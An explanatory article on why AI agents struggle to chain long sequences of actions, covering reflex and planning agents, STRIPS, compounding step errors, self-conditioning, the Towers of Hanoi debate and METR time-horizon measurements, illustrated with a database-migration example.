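# Chaining actions toward a goal: why AI agents find it hard, and how goals and sub-tasks make it workable and checkable

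## What it means to chain actions, and how reflex agents differ from planning agents

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. A warehouse robot is an agent, and so is a program built around a language model (a neural network that produces text) if it can also run commands, read files and operate other software. Action chaining means carrying out a series of actions in which later ones depend on the results of earlier ones, as people do when they cook a meal or move house. It is a different skill from perception, which means working out the present situation from raw input such as pixels, text or sensor readings, and an agent can recognise everything in front of it and still fail to complete a task.

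In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) deliberately define an agent broadly, as anything one can view as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems. Even a clock qualifies, as a degenerate agent with no input.

### A database to move

For example, a company might ask an agent to move its customer database from an ageing server to a new one, a job with eight steps.

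| Step | What must be true first | What the step makes true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the database | The old server runs and the backup disk has room | A backup file exists |
| 2. Test the backup | The backup file exists | The agent has evidence that the backup restores |
| 3. Create the new tables | The new server runs and the agent has rights on it | Empty tables with the right columns exist |
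| 4. Copy the records | The new tables exist and are empty; both servers respond | The new tables hold all the records |
| 5. Compare the counts | The copy has ended | The agent has both counts on record |
| 6. Switch the application over | The counts match | The application reads and writes on the new server |
| 7. Watch for errors | The application runs on the new server | The agent has a log of a week's errors |
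| 8. Retire the old server | The log shows nothing serious | The old server and its data are gone |

The machines enforce only some of the requirements in the middle column. Step 4 cannot run without tables to copy into, but step 6 will run even if the counts differ, and step 8 would run first thing on Monday morning, before anyone had made a backup. Whoever arranges the steps has to build the others into the order.

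Steps 2, 5 and 7 gather information and leave the customer data unchanged. Russell and Norvig treat gathering information as part of acting well. Their example is a pedestrian who should look both ways before crossing, because not having seen a truck is no excuse if the pedestrian could have looked.

### States, actions and plans

A *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what can happen next. In the migration, this includes which server the application uses, whether a backup exists, and how many records are on each machine. An *action* turns one state into another. Its *precondition* is what must be true before it can work, and its *effect* is what it makes true. A *goal* is a condition that a state can meet. In the migration, the goal is that all the customer records are on the new server, the application uses them there, and the old server is off. A *plan* is a sequence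 of actions that leads from the present state to one that meets the goal.

Much of this vocabulary comes from robot research. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a problem solver for a robot that had to navigate and push boxes about. Their solver needed a description of each action before it could chain actions together, and the description had a name, a precondition and two lists. The *add list* holds the facts that become true. The *delete list* holds the facts that stop being true, or that nobody can vouch for any longer. STRIPS expressed facts as logical formulas and used a theorem prover to test whether a precondition held, but if one simplifies a state $s$ to a plain set of facts, the bookkeeping is short. An action $a$ can run when $pre(a) \subseteq s$, and the state afterwards is

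$$s' = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a).$$

A plan $a_1, \dots, a_n$ works if each action's precondition holds in the state the earlier actions produce, and the goal holds in the final state.

The copy step's preconditions include "the new tables are empty". Copying fills the tables, so this condition is also on the step's delete list. You can't simply run the copy twice, because the condition no longer holds after the first run.

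Nilsson and Fikes avoided the *frame problem* by assuming that an action changes only what its description mentions. An earlier logic-based solver by Green had needed special axioms for everything an action leaves alone (for instance, moving the robot does not move the boxes), and might have to prove again after each move that a given box was still in its place. The convention saves a great deal of work, but it relies on the action's description being complete. For example, the description of copying records mentions no effect on the application, but a heavy copy can slow the old server until customers' requests time out.

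*Planning* is deciding which steps to take in what order, and *execution* is carrying them out. STRIPS already separates the two, with operators in the planner's model and separate routines that move the robot. Nau's lecture slides *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2025) describe planning as prediction plus search, using models of what an action will do but not how to do it. He notes that AI has traditionally treated carrying out an action as mere execution, which is sometimes fine. It works in a warehouse where robots follow bar-code stickers on the floor, because engineers designed the place to make actions predictable. For a service robot, however, "open the door" involves identifying the type of door, moving close to the knob, grasping it, turning it and pulling, with monitoring throughout. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, in *Automated Planning and Acting*, therefore place deliberation both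 before and during acting.

The simplest planning models also assume a static world with a single actor and no uncertainty, as Nau explains in his chapter on deterministic models. Such models leave out partial failures. If a copy stops halfway, the new tables are no longer empty but don't hold all the records, and the model's description of the copy step doesn't include that outcome.

### How chaining differs from perception

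In an *episodic* task, as Russell and Norvig define it, the agent receives one input and performs one action, and that action doesn't affect the next round. Their table of examples lists image analysis as episodic and taxi driving as non-episodic. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* calls non-episodic tasks *sequential*, meaning that the current decision could affect all future ones.

Consider how one would grade each. Someone gives an image classifier a thousand photographs and holds an answer key. A mistake on photograph 17 leaves photograph 18 exactly as it was, so the examiner can score one input at a time, and the share of right answers is a fair summary. The migration has no such key. The right fifth action is to compare the counts if the copy ran through, and to find out what went wrong if it did not. Each action changes the inputs that come after it, so a grader cannot mark step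 5 without knowing what the agent did in step 4. (Small error rates per step also compound over a long chain.)

Some actions also can't be undone. A wrong label affects only one item, and the examiner can correct it. But if the agent retires the old server and the backup turns out to be unreadable, the company permanently loses its customers' records.

An error may also go unnoticed until much later. Suppose the copy step garbles every accented letter. The counts match, the application starts, the log shows no errors, and the team scraps the old server. Three weeks later, a customer named Zoë complains that her name is wrong on an invoice. By then, the correct data exists only in the backup, and finding the cause means going back through five steps that all seemed to have worked.

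Whether a problem is episodic or sequential depends on the specific task, not the subject. In the later edition's example, medical diagnosis is episodic if the task is to pick a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, and sequential if the task includes proposing tests and following the course of treatment. A high score on the episodic version is therefore weak evidence about performance on the sequential one, even though doctors would call both diagnosis.

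Perception still causes failures in robotics and in agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The textbook gives two general reasons: sensors are noisy, and parts of the state may be missing from the sensor data. Its example is a car whose tail lights, brake lights and turn signals are arranged so that a single video frame does not always show whether it is braking. On a screen, a warning may sit below the edge of the window, or two windows may look alike. An agent in the migration might read the "new" count from a window that is still connected to the old server, and the counts would then match even if the copy had failed. In a perception test, this would be one wrong answer out of many, but here it could lead to the switch-over and the scrapping of the only complete set of records.

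The contrast has a limit, because an agent's misreadings affect its later actions, and its actions determine what it reads. For example, an agent can misread an error log only if it opens the log first.

### The four textbook types of agent

In principle, any agent could be specified by a table that gives an action for every possible history of inputs. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for chess would need about $35^{100}$ entries, so a real program has to compute its actions from something much smaller. Their four types of agent differ in what they use in place of the table.

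A **simple reflex agent** chooses an action by applying a condition-action rule to its present input. For example, a household thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than the set temperature, without using past temperatures or a forecast. (Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the textbook, lists thermostats among agents.) This works when the present input is enough to determine the right action, but otherwise the agent can get stuck. The later edition of the textbook describes a vacuum cleaner with two squares to clean and no location sensor. On a clean square it must move, but a rule that always moves it left fails forever if it starts on the left. Choosing the direction by coin flip gets it across in two steps on average, though random actions would be unsuitable for a task such as editing a customer database.

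A **model-based reflex agent** also keeps an internal estimate of the parts of the state that it cannot currently observe. To update the estimate, it needs to know how the world changes by itself and what its own actions do. It then applies rules as before. A better thermostat might store that the boiler started ten minutes ago and that the radiators take half an hour to warm the room. Its rule would then leave the boiler setting alone even though the room is still cold.

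A **goal-based agent** has a description of the situation it should reach, and it chooses actions by predicting their results. A car's route planner, for example, can find a route to a new destination with the same program, whereas an agent that follows reflex rules such as "turn left at the church" needs a new set of rules for each destination. A purely goal-based planner treats all routes that reach the destination as equally good.

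A **utility-based agent** assigns a number to how good each outcome is and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. A route planner of this type can compare a country road that always takes fifty minutes with a motorway that usually takes forty but sometimes jams. The textbook recommends this design when goals conflict or when no action is certain to achieve any of them.

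For long tasks, simple and model-based reflex agents both count as *reflex agents*, while goal-based and utility-based agents are *planning agents*. The difference is that planning agents use prediction to choose their actions. A model-based reflex agent has memory, but it uses its model only to estimate the present state of the world, not to compare possible futures.

### When the copy fails halfway

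Say the database has 200,000 records and the copy breaks off after 120,000. The screen shows "connection lost" and nothing else.

A simple reflex agent might have the rule "if a command fails, run it again". The copy then starts over from record 1. If the new tables forbid duplicate customer numbers, the database rejects the first record, the command fails, and the agent reruns it endlessly. If the tables allow duplicates, the outcome is worse. The second run succeeds and leaves 320,000 rows on the new server, including duplicates from the first run. The error message is gone from the screen, and the agent follows its rule for a successful command and moves on to the next step.

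Suppose a model-based reflex agent is copying records to a new server, and the connection drops after 120,000 have been confirmed. The agent has that number in its internal state and a rule such as "if a copy broke off, resume after the last confirmed record". This works if the cause was a temporary network fault. But if the new server's disk is full, the agent keeps resuming and failing at the same record, because its designer wrote no rule for full disks.

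The later edition of the textbook describes two animals whose fixed routines fail in similar ways. The sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check it, and then pulls the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she goes back to dragging it, even after dozens of such moves. The dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the way there, the beetle carries on and tries to plug the nest with nothing. A migration script that runs all eight steps without looking at any result fails like the beetle, switching the application to a database that is missing 80,000 customers. Both insects carry out quite long chains of actions, so chaining by itself does not require planning. Their routines work as long as the world matches the assumptions that evolution built in.

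A goal-based agent compares the present state with the goal and works out what the available actions would lead to. Resuming ends with 200,000 records only if the disk has room. The agent can reach the goal by enlarging the disk and then resuming, or by enlarging the disk, emptying the tables and starting again, and it has no reason to prefer either. Deleting the backup to free space would also work, unless the goal mentions the backup.

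A utility-based agent can tell these options apart. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the disk now has room and that resuming takes 1 hour, with a 10% chance that the interrupted batch left damaged records which take 20 hours to repair. Starting over takes 2.5 hours, with a 1% chance of the same damage. The expected costs are

$$1 + 0.10 \times 20 = 3.0 \text{ hours} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2.5 + 0.01 \times 20 = 2.7 \text{ hours},$$

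so the agent starts over. At a 5% chance of damage, resuming would cost 2.0 hours and win. The arithmetic is trivial and the choice hangs entirely on the estimates, which somebody or something has to supply. The textbook is frank about this: keeping track of the environment and choosing the best course of action are both hard, and perfect rationality is usually out of reach in practice because of the computation involved.

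### The loop of a language-model agent

The language-model agents that companies now use for such work run in a loop. PromptLayer's *how to build an anthropic agent loop*, a software vendor's guide, describes the loop for Claude, Anthropic's language model. The application sends the model a task and a list of tools, which are operations the application can perform, such as running a command or querying a database. The model returns either a final answer or a tool request. The application validates the request, runs it and sends back the result. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or a limit in the software stops the run.

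The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, the *harness*, runs the actions, stores the notes and applies any checks. In the migration, the model outputs a request to run the copy command, and the harness runs it. The command returns "connection lost", and the harness adds this to the transcript and sends the whole transcript back to the model. The model may then request a count of the records on the new server, and the harness returns 120,000. The cycle continues in this way, with the model reading each result and choosing the next tool call.

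Russell and Norvig described this loop in 1995. Their skeleton agent updates its memory with the new input, chooses the best action, updates its memory with that action, and repeats. In a language-model agent, the transcript serves as the memory and the model chooses the action, a step whose details take up most of the textbook's remaining chapters. With this loop, as Willison (2025) points out in *Designing agentic loops*, coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI can run the code they are writing and correct the errors. He describes them as brute-force tools for finding solutions. PromptLayer lists failures that the loop introduces, including loops that run forever, calls to unsafe tools, broken state that stays hidden, and data that the model made up instead of getting it from a tool.

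Not every system that uses a language model is an agent in this sense. Anthropic calls a system a *workflow* when predefined code fixes the path, and an *agent* when the model directs its own process and use of tools. A script that runs the eight steps in a fixed order and calls a model only to summarise the error log in step 7 is a workflow. The word "agent" has caused so much confusion that Willison, in *Building effective agents*, praised Anthropic's post just for defining it and keeping to the definition.

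The loop does not determine which of the four textbook types a language-model agent belongs to. The transcript serves as its memory, so it has more information than a simple reflex agent. If the model reads "connection lost" and outputs the call that usually follows such a message, it is acting as a model-based reflex agent. If it first works out what resuming and starting over would each lead to, and chooses on that basis, it is planning. The same model can do one on this turn and the other on the next. An observer who sees only the tool calls may not be able to tell the difference at first, because both can produce the same request to resume the copy. The difference tends to show when the usual call would fail, for example because the disk is full. Whether agents need explicit plans is disputed.

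## How small errors add up over a long task

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, its *step accuracy*, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Two steps in a row go right with probability $p \times p$, and $n$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a ten-step task about 90% of the time, a hundred-step task about 37% of the time, and a thousand-step task almost never.

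Someone planning a long task usually needs the reverse, which is the number of steps the agent can take before its chance of success drops to some level $s$. Setting $p^n = s$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives $n \ln p = \ln s$, so

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

Both logarithms are negative, so the ratio is positive. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this number the *horizon length* and usually sets $s$ at 0.5.

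| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When $p$ is close to 1, $\ln p$ is almost exactly $-(1-p)$, so the 50% horizon is about $0.69/(1-p)$. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors therefore gets ten times as far. On a test of single steps, a rise from 99% to 99.9% looks as if progress is nearly over, which is the "illusion" in the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper. They point out that horizons could keep doubling at a steady pace even as gains in step accuracy shrink.

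For something like the database migration, the right-hand column matters more than the left. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all. The formula gives a rough estimate of the difference. At a step accuracy of 0.999, an agent can attempt a task of 693 steps with a 50% chance of success, but only 10 steps if the chance must be 99%.

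The chance of success also depends on what counts as a step. The migration plan lists eight steps, and at 99% accuracy per step, all eight succeed 92% of the time. But "copy the records" might take ten separate tool calls. If every step in the plan does, the agent makes 80 calls, and at 99% accuracy per call, the chance that they all succeed falls to 45%.

### The assumptions, and LeCun's argument from them

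The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for the derivation, and credit similar ones to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

LeCun used the same algebra in a debate at New York University in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and the answer can never return to that set, then an answer of $n$ tokens is acceptable with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. LeCun concluded that nobody can fix this without a major redesign of such models.

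The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on how large $e$ is and on errors being impossible to correct. A model can write a wrong line, notice the mistake and redo it. An agent in a loop can also use error messages and record counts from its tools, which it didn't generate itself. Suppose it notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors before they do harm. If $p$ is its step accuracy, its effective error rate is then $(1-r)(1-p)$, and the horizon grows by a factor of about $1/(1-r)$. An agent with 99% step accuracy that repairs nine errors in ten has an even chance of completing roughly 690 steps, the same as an agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none.

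Repair works only on errors that someone notices and can still undo. In the migration, the agent could repair an interrupted copy, but not garbled accents it never notices or the loss of the old server. A single value of $r$ for a whole task is therefore as much a simplification as a single value of $p$.

### A long task with nothing to work out

Sinha and colleagues also tested what happens to step accuracy in practice. A model might fail at a long task because it can't work out what to do, or because it knows what to do but makes a mistake while doing it. To separate these two causes, they designed a task in which the model doesn't have to work out what to do. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, and a running total starts at zero. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to the total.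 If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −30, the total goes to 12 and then to −18. The model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so it only has to carry out the steps.

The models were Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, both from spring 2025, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The researchers told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first step. Even so, the chance that the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

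Accuracy fell from turn to turn. If it had stayed constant, a horizon of 15 steps would mean that the model got about 95.5% of steps right, which would be hard to reconcile with its near-perfect first step. Larger models lasted much longer than small ones, although the task needs no extra knowledge and most of the small models could already do a single step.

Accuracy falls even though turn 80 is no harder than turn 1. The cause may be the length of the text the model has to read, or the model's own mistakes in that text. To tell these apart, the researchers gave the model a transcript of earlier turns in which they had set the share of wrong answers, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

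Even with a flawless history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy dropped further when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model that sees its own errors becomes more likely to make new ones. Increasing model size helped only with the effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers suggest this happens because training rewards a model for producing the likeliest continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

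This breaks the independence assumption behind $p^n$. If one error raises the chance of the next, an agent that makes an early mistake can do much worse over the rest of the run than $p^n$ suggests.

The effect disappeared in *thinking* models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Qwen3 with thinking switched on was as accurate at turn 100 when all its earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. There are two plausible reasons, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Reinforcement learning may make a model less likely to continue whatever pattern it sees. Or the model may treat each turn afresh, since its reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the transcript and its new reasoning didn't refer back to old answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without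 thinking, which is some evidence for the second reason. Asking these models to double-check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

Thinking also increased how much a model could do in one go. The researchers gave each model many words at once and found the largest number it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written-out reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking counterpart of V3, managed over 100. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, reached 432 steps, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, reached 2,176. Both companies have since released newer models, so the gap between these two is out of date, but the jump from six steps to thousands still bears on LeCun's argument. If GPT-5 used ten tokens per addition, it wrote more than 20,000 tokens and was still right four times in five. Its $e$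 would have to be about one in 100,000, unless it was correcting mistakes along the way. Either would greatly weaken LeCun's claim that such models are "doomed".

Adding up numbers is a limited test of how errors build up over long tasks. A model can split a long sum into groups and add them in any order, so the single-turn test doesn't force strict chaining. The score for unbroken runs gives no credit when a model corrects an earlier mistake. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many actions to choose from and more than one plan may be right. But they also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one with simulated shopping.

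### Mistakes in unfamiliar territory

Robotics researchers had already met a related problem in *imitation learning*, where a program watches an expert and learns to do what the expert does in each situation. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the number of mistakes such a program makes can grow with the square of the task's length.

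Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of a car near the edge. The learner copies the driver well, making a mistake with a small probability $\varepsilon$ on each step. But its first mistake takes it towards the edge, where it has few examples to copy, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong.

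The square comes from adding up these losses. In a task of $T$ steps, the first mistake happens at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and it can then cost up to $T - t + 1$ steps. The expected number of mistakes is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows like $\varepsilon T^2$. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, as in labelling photographs, the total would be only $\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the learner in this worst case makes about 0.055 mistakes on average over 10 steps and 4.9 over 100, so a task ten times as long brings almost ninety times as many mistakes.

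This is a worst case, and it counts mistakes, whereas $p^n$ gives the chance of making none. The count matters most when partial success is worth something. A car that can steer back from the edge loses only a few steps per mistake, so its total number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to $T$. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the learner in the situations its own actions lead to, where the expert's recordings don't help.

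Self-conditioning resembles the steering program's failure but has a different cause. The steering program fails because a car near the edge is unlike anything in its training. The language model in the running-sum test is given a familiar kind of text, a list of sums with wrong answers, and continues the pattern by producing more wrong answers. In both cases the agent's own errors change its inputs, so practice on its own runs, which reinforcement learning provides, is a plausible remedy for both.

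### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

In 2025, researchers argued over whether thinking models' failures on long tasks show that they can't reason. Much of the argument was about the Towers of Hanoi, a nineteenth-century puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

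A solver moves $n$ disks by moving the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, moving the largest disk to its destination, and then moving the $n-1$ on top of it. The method is short to describe but long to carry out, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. The minimum is $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks, 127 for seven and 1,023 for ten.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave thinking models this puzzle and three others. The models solved the small versions, but their success rate fell to zero as the researchers added disks. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The models also wrote less reasoning on the hardest versions, where one would expect more. The researchers took these results as a sign of basic limits in how such models reason.

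Alex Lawsen replied the same month that the largest Hanoi solutions were too long for the models' output limits, and that a model could write a short program that prints every move. He also showed that the researchers had marked models down for failing to solve some of the larger river-crossing puzzles, which had no solution.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models failed at Hanoi because of errors in execution. The models followed the right method for many moves before they went wrong, so they evidently knew it. The formula partly supports this. An agent that gets 99.9% of moves right solves seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks, which take 4,095 moves, less than 2% of the time. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the agent's accuracy per move hasn't changed. If the models already knew the method, giving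 it to them would change nothing, which is what Shojaee and colleagues saw.

So a collapse on Hanoi is weak evidence about reasoning. (A later system made more than a million moves without an error by having model calls vote on each one.) But execution errors don't explain why models in the Apple study wrote less on harder puzzles, or why a model that could get through 31 moves of Hanoi went wrong within a handful of moves on a solvable river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11. At 99.9% accuracy per move, there would be only about a 1% chance of failure over 11 moves. The model probably failed to find the right moves in the first place.

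### Task length in human time

Outside of puzzles, nobody knows in advance how many steps an agent will need. METR, an evaluation organisation in Berkeley, therefore measures task length by how long the work takes a skilled person. It times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's success rate against the human time. The model's *time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

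Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded time horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours. METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months, and more recent models have exceeded that pace.

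Estimates at the top of this range are very uncertain, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy." METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few harder tasks remained to establish its upper limit.

METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. According to the same article, the doubling time on the plot before the update was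 four months.

The tasks themselves also favour long horizons. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, one of which is that very few of them are "punishing". An agent can usually make a mistake, notice it and try again. This is good evidence that agents can recover from errors, and so against LeCun's assumption that there is no way back. But a company can learn little from a 12-hour horizon about a job in which one wrong command destroys the only copy of its data.

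### Testing a constant failure rate

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that the METR data might follow a very simple law, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance. If its 50% horizon is $h$, it completes a task of length $t$ with probability

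$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

This is $p^n$ again, with minutes in place of steps. It gives a testable prediction that the 80% horizon should be $h \times \ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or about $0.32h$, a little under a third of the 50% horizon.

For a fair test, both figures have to come from the same set of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models. The new values mostly fell within the old margins of error, but GPT-5's estimate rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly 3 hours. The pairs below all come from the older set. The figures for GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier model o3 are METR's, relayed in a series of forum posts, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

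| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon that Ord's model predicts | 80% horizon that METR measured | Measured 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 9% |

The prediction is too high each time, and for Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of more than three. Claude Mythos Preview comes closer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads its 80% horizon off METR's chart as 4 hours, which is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon of 16 hours or more, still below the predicted third. The three ratios and one upper bound all fall below the prediction, though this is a small sample and METR's margins are too wide to make much of any single ratio.

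A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks suit an agent well, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half suit it badly, with a half-life of 1 hour, its 50% horizon over the whole mixture is about 2 hours 36 minutes. A constant failure rate would then give an 80% horizon of 50 minutes, but the mixture's is 38 minutes, because the agent often fails at the badly suited tasks even when they are short. On long tasks, the agent succeeds more often than a constant failure rate would predict, because its failure rate stays low on the tasks that suit it.

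In OpenAI's records of its own research work, agents' success rate fell less on longer tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length squares the success rate, so 46% would fall to 21%. In March, the two rates were 23% and 13%, while squaring 23% gives 5%. Success also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

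Naam draws a harsher conclusion from company data. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. He says the estimates people extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since he isn't comparing against horizons that METR measured for the same models. Part may also come from how task length is timed. A generally skilled programmer can take up to ten times as long as someone who knows the particular code, so an hour on METR's scale isn't the same amount of work as an hour inside OpenAI. Even with generous allowances for these differences, a company that wants four successes in five can't reliably work out how long its agents' tasks can be by dividing a benchmark's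 50% horizon by three.

### Why the kind of work matters

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, varied task length and type of work separately. They built 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four classes by how long they would take a human, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten openly available models attempted each task several times, for 23,392 runs in total. To credit partial progress, the researchers split each task into three to six weighted parts and scored each part an agent got right.

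In software, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In web research it fell from 0.80 to 0.63. In document processing it fell only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.71.

The explanation is mostly the number of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because people spend much of that time reading and a model can take in a file at once. A software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. The long document tasks therefore had a small $n$ in $p^n$. Human time is a decent stand-in for the number of steps only when comparing tasks within one kind of work.

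Khanal and colleagues also claim that success decays faster than $p^n$, but their evidence for this is thinner. They treat a "long" task as four times the length of a short one and raise the short-task success rate to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% on long ones, and its actual rate was 22%. But eight of the ten models in their results did better on long tasks than this calculation predicts. The average success rate across all ten was 76% on short tasks, which predicts 34% on long ones, and the actual average was about 50%. The factor of four is also a guess, since a task in the "long" class takes a person at least six times as long as one in the "short" class.

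Agents also fail more often before finishing even the first part of a task when the task is very long. For the model GLM-4.5 Air, these early failures rose from 1% of runs on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. The researchers take this as a sign that one error leads to another, but it could equally mean that the first part of a big software job is harder than the first part of a small one.

An earlier test of customer-service agents shows that tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-4o completed 61% of tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have completed only 2% on all eight. Evidently the model nearly always got some tasks right and nearly always got others wrong.

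For a specific job, rehearsals give a better estimate than any published average. Suppose the company has the agent run the migration 20 times on copies of its servers, at 80 tool calls a run, and finds four errors that the agent did not repair. That's one per 400 calls, or a step accuracy of 0.9975 after repairs, and $0.9975^{80}$ gives an 82% chance that the real run finishes without an unrepaired error. Twenty clean rehearsals would be more encouraging but not conclusive, because an agent that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 20 runs without a failure.

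## Why the right sequence of actions is hard to find

In the running-sum test, the model received every step in advance and only had to carry them out. Most real tasks don't come with the steps. An agent told to move a database, for example, has to work out which commands to run and in what order, and it can get this wrong even if it executes every command perfectly. The right sequence is hard to find because the number of possible sequences is huge, results often arrive long after the actions that caused them, and the agent has to act to learn some of the facts it needs.

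### The number of possible sequences

If an agent can choose among $b$ actions at each step and the task takes $d$ steps, there are $b^d$ possible sequences. With 20 possible commands and eight steps, that is $20^8$, or about 26 billion, which a computer testing a billion sequences a second would finish in 26 seconds. But if the migration takes 80 tool calls, there are about $10^{104}$ sequences, too many for any computer to test.

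Planning programs therefore don't test whole sequences one by one. Preconditions rule out most sequences. Of the 40,320 possible orders for the eight migration steps, only 27 satisfy the requirements in the table. Steps 3 to 8 have to come in that order, and the backup and its test can fall almost anywhere among them. In six of the 27, the agent tests the backup only after the old server is gone, so the table evidently lacks a precondition that any administrator would add.

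A planner can also save work by recording which states it has visited, since many sequences lead to the same state. But $n$ yes-or-no facts allow up to $2^n$ states, so the number of states can grow exponentially too. Even ten blocks on a table can be arranged in about 59 million ways.

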